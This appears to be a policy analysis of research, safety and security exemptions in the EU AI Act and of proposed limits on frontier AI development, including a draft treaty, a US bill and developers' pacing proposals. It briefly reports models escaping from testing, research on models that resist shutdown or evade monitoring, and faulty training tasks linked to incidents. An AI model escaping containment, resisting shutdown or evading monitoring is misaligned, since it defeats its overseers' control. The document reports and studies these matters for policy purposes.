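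The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal cases could open that month or in January. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

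Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The companies could argue that they were still testing and that Article 2(8) therefore applies. That exemption excludes real-world testing, but this may not defeat the argument, because the exclusion seems to concern planned tests and nobody planned these break-ins.

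The AI Office has a better argument if the models were already on the market or reached it later. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks over a model's whole life, including development before release. The argument would be harder to make for a model that never left the company, and would depend on whether internal deployment counts.

Official guidance on the exemptions has been slow. In its 2025 proposal to simplify the Act, the Commission recognised the need for guidelines on Articles 2(6) and 2(8), mainly because of medical AI. It planned to issue guidance in 2026, and people had asked for more detail on the research exemptions (Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines implementing AI Act*). They were especially concerned about pre-clinical research and product development (EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*).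 In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk (Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026)). In June the Council of the EU gave final approval to the simplified rules (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)).

A definition of research may instead come from data protection law. Wyber expects that any definition the EU adopts for the GDPR could become a reference point for other EU laws. The Council's draft requires "verifiable and transparent results". If regulators applied that wording to the AI Act, researchers might have to publish a model to show that their work was scientific, and could then lose the exemption for publishing it.

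## The EU AI Act's exceptions for workplace safety, national security and bias testing

The AI Act makes exemptions for safety, security and fairness, as well as for scientific research. Employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Systems used only for national security fall outside the Act. Developers may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to correct bias, and may reuse other personal data in a regulatory sandbox.

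| Provision | Purpose condition | Limits on the data afterwards | Limits on the system afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition, Article 5(1)(f) | Medical or safety reasons | None in the Act, but official guidelines rule out other uses | The ban returns if an employer uses the system for another reason. |
| National security, Article 2(3) | Exclusively military, defence or national security purposes | None | The Act applies once somebody uses the system for another purpose. |
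| Bias testing, Article 4a | Strictly necessary to detect and correct bias | Limits on reuse and access, no transfer, deletion | None |
| Sandboxes, Article 59 | Solely to develop, train and test certain AI systems | Isolation, no decisions about the people concerned, deletion | None |

The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition and national security apply to the AI system and mostly don't cover its data. Its rules on bias testing and sandboxes tightly control the data but don't restrict the resulting model.

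The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. (A similar bill to amend the GDPR is still pending.) The omnibus widened the permission for bias testing and left the other three provisions unchanged. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Developers may still test whether their models can generate such material where national law gives them a defence, much as Britain now plans to allow.

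### The ban on inferring emotions

The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition has applied since February 2025 and covers workplaces, schools and universities. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include it (Global Workplace Law & Policy, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, 2025). Lawmakers doubted that software can read emotions reliably, and workers and students are in a weak position to refuse it.

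The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice, heartbeat or way of typing. It does not stop an employer from searching the wording of employees' emails for signs of frustration.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) count job applicants as workers for this purpose. The Commission also considers it illegal to detect depression at work. A recruiter who ran a hospital's depression model on applicants' voices would therefore probably break the ban, regardless of where the model came from or why its training data were collected. An insurer that ran the same model on callers would not break the ban, because callers are customers.

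The exemption covers systems intended "for medical or safety reasons", and the Act defines neither term. The Commission reads both narrowly:

- Medical use means therapy with certified medical devices, or help for people with conditions such as autism. It does not include monitoring general wellbeing or looking for burnout.
- Safety means protecting life and health. Preventing theft or fraud does not qualify.
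- The employer must have an explicit need, judged objectively, and no less intrusive way to meet it. It should limit how long it monitors, and how many people.
- Nobody may use the data for any other purpose.

The last of these is an output condition. It appears only in the guidelines, which are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could decide that the Act contains no such rule.

The Commission also accepts one use that the Act does not mention. A call centre may analyse its employees' emotions to train them, provided that the results never reach the personnel department or affect anyone's job. The use is legal only because of these limits on the results, and the same software would be illegal if a manager read its reports.

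### Why fatigue is different

Recital 18 of the Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition of emotion recognition. It gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. The ban therefore doesn't cover a camera that detects drooping eyelids, and a haulage company can install one without relying on the safety exemption.

This spares a useful safety device from a ban aimed at something else. But the Commission's rule against other uses covers only data collected under the exemption, so it does not protect the drivers. If the company later ranks them by how often they looked tired, the drivers have to rely mainly on data protection law.

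The distinction also depends on what a supplier claims to measure. The same eyelid movements could indicate fatigue, which an employer may monitor, or boredom, which it may monitor only where a lapse of attention would be dangerous, so a supplier has a reason to describe its product as a fatigue monitor. The Commission warns employers not to evade the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude", and a court could treat a false claim about fatigue the same way.

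### A stress monitor that ends up in performance reviews

Suppose a chemical plant gives wristbands to workers who handle dangerous substances. Software infers acute stress from their heartbeats and alerts the shift leader, who pauses the work. The Commission would probably accept this use, because it allows stress monitoring where stress creates a specific danger. A year later, the personnel department adds each worker's average stress score to the annual review.

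| Rule | Does it catch the second use? |
|---|---|
| The AI Act's ban | Yes, if the department runs the system to assess workers. This is less certain if it only reads stored scores, because the Act bans the "use" of a system. |
| The Commission's guidelines | Yes. They name performance assessment as a forbidden use of such data, but they are not binding. |
| The GDPR | Almost certainly. The link between the purposes is weak, the data are sensitive and the workers could suffer. |
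| The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | Not yet. For systems used in employment they start on 2 December 2027, after the Omnibus postponed them. |
| National law and collective agreements | Perhaps. The Act lets both protect workers more strongly. |

Breaching the ban carries the Act's heaviest penalty, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, so the uncertainty about stored scores matters. However, an employer that kept producing scores for use in reviews would struggle to argue that it ran the system only for safety.

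The shift leader's own decisions are harder to deal with. If one worker sets off the alarm every week, moving him away from the chemicals is a reasonable safety measure, even if the new job pays less. The exemption covers that decision, and the worker could hardly prove that the shift leader just wanted to get rid of him. The plant could reduce both problems by deleting the readings at the end of each shift, so that the personnel department couldn't use them.

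People who work through platforms such as delivery apps have stronger formal protection. A 2024 directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, bans platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state, with no exemption for safety.

### National security and the way back into the Act

Article 2(3), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI systems "where and in so far as" they are marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the use rather than the user, so a private contractor working for an intelligence agency can benefit from it. EU agencies such as Europol, which supports national police forces, cannot.

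Under Recital 24, the Act applies to a national security system when it is used for another purpose, even temporarily. Suppose an intelligence agency buys a face-recognition system to find foreign spies, and the police borrow it for a week to look for burglars. The Act covers the police's use, and they must check beforehand that the system complies. The agency's own use of the system to find spies remains exempt.

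If a manufacturer offers a system from the start to both a national security agency and customers outside national security, the system is "dual use" and the manufacturer must make it comply with the Act. The agency's own use remains excluded.

This re-entry clause is fairly complete on paper, because it covers temporary use and makes a particular party responsible. In practice, a change of use can be hard to detect. A company that turns a research model into a product has to offer it to customers, so a regulator can see it, but an intelligence agency can lend a system to the police without anyone outside knowing. The Act doesn't require the agency to report the loan, and the police, who have to ensure compliance, would benefit from ignoring the rules.

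National security and law enforcement can be hard to tell apart, even with full information. The Commission notes that the Court of Justice treats preventing terrorism as part of national security. But the Act's definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security, so a search for a suspected bomber could fall under either.

The choice greatly affects live face recognition in public places. Police may use it only for listed purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack. They need approval from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start using it and request approval within 24 hours. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and notify two regulators of each use. The Act imposes none of these requirements on an intelligence agency acting for national security.

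The re-entry clause also covers use of the system, not use of its results. If the agency runs a search at detectives' request, it is using the system for law enforcement and the Act should apply. If it runs the search for its own reasons and later gives the police a name, the police have arguably never used the system. In Germany, the constitutional test for reusing intrusively collected data would still limit what the agency could pass on.

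Governments justify the exclusion mainly by citing the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to each member state. Recital 24 adds that intelligence work has special operational needs, and that international law is a better framework for military AI. The Commission's 2021 draft excluded only military systems, and the member states' governments added national security during the negotiations.

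Civil liberties groups, including EDRi, opposed adding a general exclusion for national security. They feared that governments could invoke it to avoid the Act's bans, and wanted them to justify each case instead. The Court of Justice has held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. That helps when the claim is false, but much less when it is genuine, because lawmakers put such systems outside the Act. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the national bodies that oversee intelligence agencies are strong enough, and these bodies vary widely between countries.

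### Sensitive data for finding bias

A company that sells recruitment software can't easily check whether the software ranks applicants from an ethnic minority lower unless it knows which applicants belong to one. The GDPR generally forbids processing data on ethnicity, health, religion and similar matters without a special justification, and the AI Act provides one for this kind of check.

The permission was originally in Article 10(5) and covered only providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a six days before it was due to take effect. The new article also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of all other AI systems and models. They may rely on it only for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. The European Parliament and Council give the example of software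 that scores applications for public permits.

Six conditions apply to everyone who relies on the permission. For the recruitment company, they mean roughly this:

1. **Other data must be inadequate.** If invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name would reveal the bias, the company must use those.
2. **Technology must limit reuse.** The company must also use state-of-the-art security and replace names with codes. It might keep ethnicity in a separate database that its product engineers can't search.
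3. **Only authorised people may have access.** They must keep the data confidential, and the company must document who sees them.
4. **No other party may receive the data or gain access to them.**
5. **The company must delete the data** once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. **Its records must explain** why it strictly needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

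The bias-testing exception is much tighter than the GDPR's research exemption, which has no general ban on sharing. The Omnibus greatly increased the number of organisations that may hold data under the exception but kept all six limits, so an exemption can be extended to more organisations without relaxing its conditions.

Read literally, the fourth condition prevents an outside auditor from examining the data, which leaves the testing to the company with the most to lose from a bad result. Once the data is deleted, nobody can repeat the test, and the company may have to collect the data again if an update brings the bias back. The fifth condition is also vague about when the data must be deleted. Developers seldom remove bias completely, so a company could argue that it hasn't finished correcting its model and keep the data until the end of a retention period that it largely sets itself.

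The permission already applies, but the duty to check for bias starts only in December 2027 for most high-risk systems, including recruitment software.

### Reusing personal data in a sandbox

Article 59 goes further by covering personal data collected for a different purpose. According to the European Commission's *Recital 140*, the article provides the legal basis that the GDPR requires for this change of purpose, but the GDPR's other duties still apply.

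A company might want to use old hospital records to develop software that detects sepsis. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 59* lists ten conditions for doing so.

| Condition | Applied to the sepsis software |
|---|---|
| (a) The system must serve a substantial public interest in a listed area. | Detecting disease is listed, as are the environment, energy, transport and public services. |
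| (b) The data must be necessary to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. | The company must show that anonymous or invented records would not be enough. |
| (c) Somebody must monitor the risks to the people concerned. | The company must be able to stop the processing. |
| (d) The data must stay in an isolated environment. | Only authorised staff may open the records. |
| (e) Personal data created in the sandbox may not leave it. | A patient's sepsis score stays inside. The company may share the original records only as data protection law allows. |
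| (f) The processing may not lead to decisions affecting the people in the data. | No patient's treatment changes because of the experiment. |
| (g) The company must protect the data and delete them. | Deletion is due when the company leaves the sandbox, or earlier if the retention period ends. |
| (h) The company must keep logs while it takes part. | It may discard them afterwards, unless another law requires it to keep them. |
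| (i) It must keep a full description of the training and testing. | A later buyer or regulator can learn how the company made the software. |
| (j) The authorities must publish a short summary. | Patients can find out that the project exists. |

Condition (f) turns functional separation, which the GDPR leaves to a recital, into a binding rule.

Condition (h) is weaker than it should be. It lets the company discard the logs at the end of the project, which is when an investigator might first want to use them to check whether anybody had misused the records.

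Police forces need a specific law before they can use a sandbox in this way, and the same ten conditions then apply. It will take time to find out how well the conditions work, because the Omnibus gave member states until August 2027 to open their sandboxes, a year later than first planned.

### The model after the data are gone

Both articles require the company to delete personal data, and neither mentions the model. Leaving the model out makes sense when it has been corrected for bias, because deleting it would also delete the correction. The company also used the data lawfully, so there is no reason to impose the kind of penalty that American regulators have used against models built on wrongly obtained data.

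If a company used the sensitive data only to compare how often its model rejected applicants from each group, it is left with a few percentages after deleting the data. If it retrained the model on the data, some of the data may survive in the weights. A retrained model that failed the European Data Protection Board's test for anonymity would still contain data that the company should have deleted, and selling the model could also break the ban on transfer.

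The Act expects sandboxes to help products reach the market, so the sepsis software is meant to be used outside the sandbox once it passes the test. Article 59 requires the company to develop it for a public interest such as health, but does not require later owners to keep to that interest. An insurer could adapt the software to estimate which customers will need expensive care. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposed rule would prevent this by tying the model to its original purpose. The AI Act instead regulates the insurer's use by treating health insurance pricing as high-risk, and the duties for high-risk uses also start in December 2027.

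Testing a hiring model for bias can produce a second model that is more dangerous than the corrected one. If few applicants have stated their ethnicity, a company might train a model to guess it from the rest of the CV, so that it can test the whole dataset. An employer could use that second model to discriminate. Article 4a requires the company to delete the ethnicity data used to train the second model, but not the model itself.

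Other rules close part of this gap. If the second model guesses ethnicity from faces, the Act's separate ban on biometric categorisation applies. The company may still label a lawfully acquired set of photographs, but nobody may use the model to infer an individual's race. No such ban covers a model that works from names and addresses. An employer that used such a model on job applicants would be processing sensitive data under the GDPR and probably breaking discrimination law, but those laws could be enforced only if someone discovered the practice.

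## Safety research under limits on AI development

Campaigners, legislators and developers have recently proposed limits on AI development itself. All of these limits could affect safety research, even when they don't mention it. Much of this research produces methods, such as ways of getting a model to follow instructions or of finding out what it is doing. Nobody can make researchers forget a method they have read about, whereas a regulator can order a company to delete a dataset or a model.

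### Why a limit has to deal with safety research

Supporters of a slowdown mostly want it to give safety research time to catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". A limit that also stopped safety research would defeat this purpose.

Safety researchers often do things that limits on AI development would forbid. They train models, sometimes with deliberate flaws, and want to study the most capable ones. A method that makes a model easier to control can also make it more useful, and so help its developer build and sell the next one. If a law doesn't mention safety research, researchers have to guess whether they may continue. But a law that exempts anything called safety research lets developers carry on with ordinary work under that name.

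### Learning from human feedback

The best-known example of a safety method with commercial uses dates from 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Reinforcement learning trains software by rewarding good results, so somebody has to define a good result in code. If the definition is slightly wrong, the software may learn to satisfy it in a harmful way. The researchers offered their method partly as a step towards solving this safety problem. It has three stages, which repeat:

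1. A person watches two short clips of the software's behaviour and picks the better one.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If it gives the clips scores of *a* and *b*, it predicts that the person will pick the first with probability eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent.
3. The software trains to get high scores from the reward model, and the person then judges new clips.

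The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without having to define one in code. They used about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) compared GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had also trained on sample answers and on people's rankings of its output. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT about 85 per cent of the time. The extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

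Critics conclude that safety research sped up capabilities. A cheap method turned a text predictor into a product that millions of people wanted, which brought more money and competition into AI. The 2022 InstructGPT results partly support them. OpenAI told the people ranking answers for training to put helpfulness first, and the model wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when users asked for it.

Defenders of the method reply that it made useful products safer. On one test InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. It also produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful, though it was no less biased. Developers also use human feedback to train models to refuse dangerous requests. In 2023 Christiano argued that the research had sped up AI only modestly and that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could attempt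 harder problems.

Both accounts fit the evidence and differ mainly over how soon commercial developers would have found the method anyway, which nobody can measure. An exemption for safety research would rightly have covered the 2017 experiment, but a condition on the researchers' purpose would not have affected ChatGPT five years later.

### Measuring safety separately from capability

If purpose is a poor guide, one could instead measure whether research improves safety more than capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the usual safety benchmarks can show this. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

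Researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on one scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation and gave each model a single capabilities score.

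The researchers then ranked the models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety. They repeated the calculation with the amount of training computation, which they knew or could estimate for 21 of the models.

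Two of the benchmarks measure how much people like a model's answers, which is what human feedback trains a model to improve.

| Benchmark | How it works | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | A language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions. | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | People compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. | 62.1% | 61.5% |

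For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, and the researchers counted anything below 40 per cent as low. MT-Bench therefore tracked capability about as closely as a capability benchmark would. Some of the best models without chat training beat many chat models on it. A developer could raise a model's MT-Bench score by training a larger model and then advertise the higher score as better alignment, meaning that the model follows people's intentions more closely.

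Ren and colleagues also discuss the main defence of alignment research, which is that a model in an unfamiliar situation may keep its abilities but pursue the wrong goal. Alignment would then need separate work even if it usually improves along with abilities. They answer that if such cases matter most, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. This is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the research is useless.

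The correlations describe a group of models, but an individual method can have quite different effects. People preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model, trained with human feedback, to those of a model over 100 times its size, even though the training slightly lowered the small model's scores on some standard capability tests. By those tests, OpenAI had improved alignment without improving capability, but it had also made the model much more useful to customers, which is what critics of the research worry about.

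Judging a method would require testing the same model for both safety and usefulness before and after applying it. The results would show the method's effects but not why someone developed it, because a sincere safety researcher can produce a commercial breakthrough, and a company that only wants happier customers can make its model more honest. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is good, since the benchmark might measure something trivial.

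The study used models from 2024 or earlier, so its figures may differ for current ones. Reporting how strongly new safety benchmarks correlate with capability, as the study recommends, would still help a regulator spot misleading claims. It would help less with an exemption, because researchers need to know whether a project is allowed before there are any results to measure.

### What three proposals say about safety work

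The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill with a similar aim, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Two months later Anthropic adopted a much smaller limit on itself.

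| | MIRI's draft treaty | The US bill, as its sponsors summarise it | Anthropic's waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Large training runs, and research that would bring superintelligence closer | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | Using a new frontier model for research on capabilities |
| Safety work | Allows exemptions for "safety evaluations". The article on research doesn't mention alignment. | No exemption mentioned | Not mentioned, but the wording leaves it free |
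| Who decides | An international technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes | A new federal agency | Anthropic |
| How long it lasts | Potentially decades | The ban is permanent. The pause lasts until the agency has rules in place. | 14 days for each model |

The draft treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval from American and Chinese inspectors for training with more than 10²². The treaty's technical body could exempt activities "such as safety evaluations", medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the upper limit. An evaluation tests a model, so "safety evaluations" does not clearly cover developing a new way to control one. The body's director-general could also exempt other activities they considered safe.

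Article VIII restricts research according to its likely effect, whatever the researcher's motive. It covers only work that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Research into how a model computes its answers should therefore need no exemption if it doesn't make models more capable or cheaper to train. The article lists medicine, climate modelling and other specialised fields as permitted but does not mention alignment.

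Human feedback is a harder case. The final stage of training the largest InstructGPT model took about 5 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the treaty's threshold for requiring approval. Only Article VIII could have stopped the work, if officials had classified human feedback as an improved training method that significantly increases capabilities. An official could hardly have foreseen that increase in 2017, when the researchers were using human feedback to train simulated robots and agents that played video games.

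Under the treaty, each country would also set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries, with reports going to the technical body's research division. If the division classified a method as prohibited, nobody could publish it, teach it or fund further work on it. This is an output condition for ideas, and it works only if they stay secret. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. Under that act, information about nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private researcher produces it. Such secrecy would seriously hamper safety research, because other researchers could not check a secret method or use it to make their own models safer.

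The research division could redraw the boundary between permitted and restricted work, but the United States and China could each veto a change. In an emergency, the director-general could change it alone for 30 days. One suggested condition for lifting the limits is that the field has a years-long record of solving alignment problems. The treaty's aim therefore depends on alignment research succeeding, and it would help to state explicitly that this research may continue and to include a procedure for doubtful methods.

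*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary of their US bill, mentions no exemption for safety research. Neither does the earlier press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill's new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to subvert shutdown commands. That would require technical work, so the sponsors presumably expect some safety research to continue.

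The press release also includes systems with such abilities in the ban itself. A laboratory that trains a small model to resist being switched off, to learn how to prevent that behaviour, might then be building a banned system. People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Britain's ban on AI-generated child abuse images caused a similar problem, which Parliament dealt with by allowing authorised testing.

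Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors themselves say AI already in use has the traits their bill would ban. If so, the bill could also prohibit developing the models that safety researchers study. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the sponsors want a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Such a department could license safety laboratories, but only if Congress gave it that power.

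Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment in full. The commitment restricts only that use, so safety researchers can use the model from the first day.

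The word "aimed" again makes the rule depend on purpose. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). Suppose a team uses the new model to find and repair faulty tasks. The repairs should make the next model behave better and may also make it more capable. The team could honestly call this safety research, although capabilities researchers would want the same repairs.

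The quoted commitment also doesn't restrict how findings are used. If a safety team discovers a better training method on the third day, capabilities researchers may use it at once, as long as they don't use the new model. Outsiders could at least check how staff use the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts with access like an employee's.

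Amodei proposes a short wait of 60 to 90 days for a future law, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The wait would give safety researchers a head start with the new model, which would be more useful if AI could do much of their work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls developers' plans to use AI this way "nebulous" and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Scher and colleagues are also sceptical, arguing that early AI systems doing this research may be too weak to solve alignment, or may not be aligned themselves.

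### Limits tied to measured capability

A limit on how capable a model may be does not depend on the purpose of the research. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a measure that developers could share. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training.

If a model gives a probability of one quarter to each word that actually comes next, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct word. (Models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words.) KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 on its internal source code.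 That is a perplexity of about 2.7 if OpenAI used natural logarithms.

Under the proposal, each developer would adopt the same limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Safety researchers could work on any model within the limit, so nobody would have to decide whether a project was really about safety. Their progress would allow developers to move to the next limit.

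Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, values loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技 reports them with his figures:

- **It misses later training.** Loss measures a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 yet scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit would have stopped the less capable model first.
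- **Developers could cheat.** They could change the training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable.
- **It could make development riskier.** Developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from people's intentions.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. The history of human feedback supports the first objection. OpenAI applied this feedback after pretraining, so a limit on GPT-3's loss would have allowed every step from GPT-3 to InstructGPT.

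Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would allow. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If the leading companies' private models behave the same way, such a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts the result would transfer neatly, especially if a limit pushed all developers towards other methods.

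Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measurements would detect a safety method that made models much more capable. But they come only after training, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities beforehand. For this reason, Scher and colleagues chose to limit computation, though they would also prefer to limit capability.

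A capability limit could hinder safety research, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in models above the limit, and studying it would require an exemption. Developers would also have to agree on what counts as adequate monitoring, and an agreement among competitors could raise the antitrust questions that the Schiff and Banks bill is meant to settle.

### Access for vetted users

A developer can also restrict who uses its models' most dangerous capabilities. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A hospital's security team, for example, may need a model that can write a working attack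 to test the hospital's defences, and Anthropic can give the team access to one without giving everyone access.

Vetting users is easier to enforce than a purpose condition on a published model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights. But the developer still has to judge applicants' intentions from their applications, and a legitimate security firm may employ a dishonest engineer.

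The developer also chooses who gets access, and could refuse researchers likely to criticise its products, as Longpre and his colleagues feared would happen with safe harbours. Alignment is not one of the two fields that Anthropic names, so a university group studying whether models deceive their users might not qualify, although it may also want to test a version with fewer safeguards.

Vetting controls who can use a model but does little to control what those users learn from it. If a vetted laboratory discovers a general training method and publishes it, any developer can use it, including one whose application Anthropic would have refused. Anthropic could require approval before publication, but it would then decide whether the public and its competitors learned of methods that might make the competitors' models safer.

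## How the exemptions eroded, and which held

In the eight cases, exemptions usually eroded because an output made for a genuine purpose later proved useful for something else. False claims about purpose caused little of the erosion. The American exemptions for security research and for sharing threat information have the best records. In both, somebody regularly has a duty or a strong motive to look for abuse.

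### The cases side by side

| Case | Protected purpose | Limit on outputs | Who must prove the purpose | When it ends | What is known about the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR research exemption | Scientific research | None on findings or models | The controller | No end date | UK Biobank shared anonymised data with insurers. Nobody has shown that they used it to set prices. |
| Security data | Twitter: securing accounts. Eurodac: assigning asylum claims | Twitter: its own promises. Eurodac: asylum use only, until 2015 | Twitter: the FTC had to show deception. Eurodac: police must justify each search. | No end date | Twitter used contact details for advertising. The EU opened Eurodac to the police. |
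| EU copyright exemption for research | Text and data mining for scientific research | No preferential access for a company that controls the research body | The research body, though the photographer had to show preferential access | No end date | Stability AI sold access to a model trained on LAION's dataset. |
| US copyright exemption for security research | Good-faith security research | Findings must primarily promote security or safety. | Probably the researcher | After three years, unless renewed | No publicly known attacker has used the exemption as cover. |
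| Sharing threat information | 2015 Act: cybersecurity. AI bill: six listed AI risks | 2015 Act: cybersecurity for companies, a longer list for agencies. AI bill: security use and internal controls | 2015 Act: no express rule. AI bill: the developer | 2015 Act: 11 December 2026, unless renewed. AI bill: no end date | Recent official reviews of the 2015 Act found no privacy violations. The AI bill is not law. |
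| AI Act: research | Scientific research | The Act applies once somebody markets the system or puts it to another use. | No express rule | No end date | Researchers had found little avoidance by June 2025. |
| AI Act: safety, security and bias | Workers' safety, national security, fairness | Strict for data used in bias tests, none for the resulting models | Bias tests: the organisation must record why it needs the data. National security: no express rule | No end date | Unknown |
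| Limits on AI development | Safety research, where the text mentions it | Draft treaty: secrecy for prohibited methods. Anthropic's waiting period: none on findings | Draft treaty: an international body decides. Anthropic: the company decides. | Draft treaty: perhaps after decades. Anthropic: 14 days per model | Most are proposals. OpenAI used a safety method in ChatGPT, but no exemption was involved. |

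The burden of proof explains little of why some exemptions held and others eroded. LAION could show that it was doing research, and so could most hospitals, but proving the original purpose doesn't determine how anyone uses the output later.

End dates look more promising because the two exemptions that expire have the best records, but they don't ensure that lawmakers discuss abuse. The Senate's dispute over the 2015 Act is mostly about social media. Banks, utilities and other industries want the Act's protections to last through 2035, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. If Congress agreed and left the rest of the Act alone, the inspectors general would still review the government's use of the data every two years. That review has produced more evidence about reuse than the three short renewals have.

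### Sorting the cases by route

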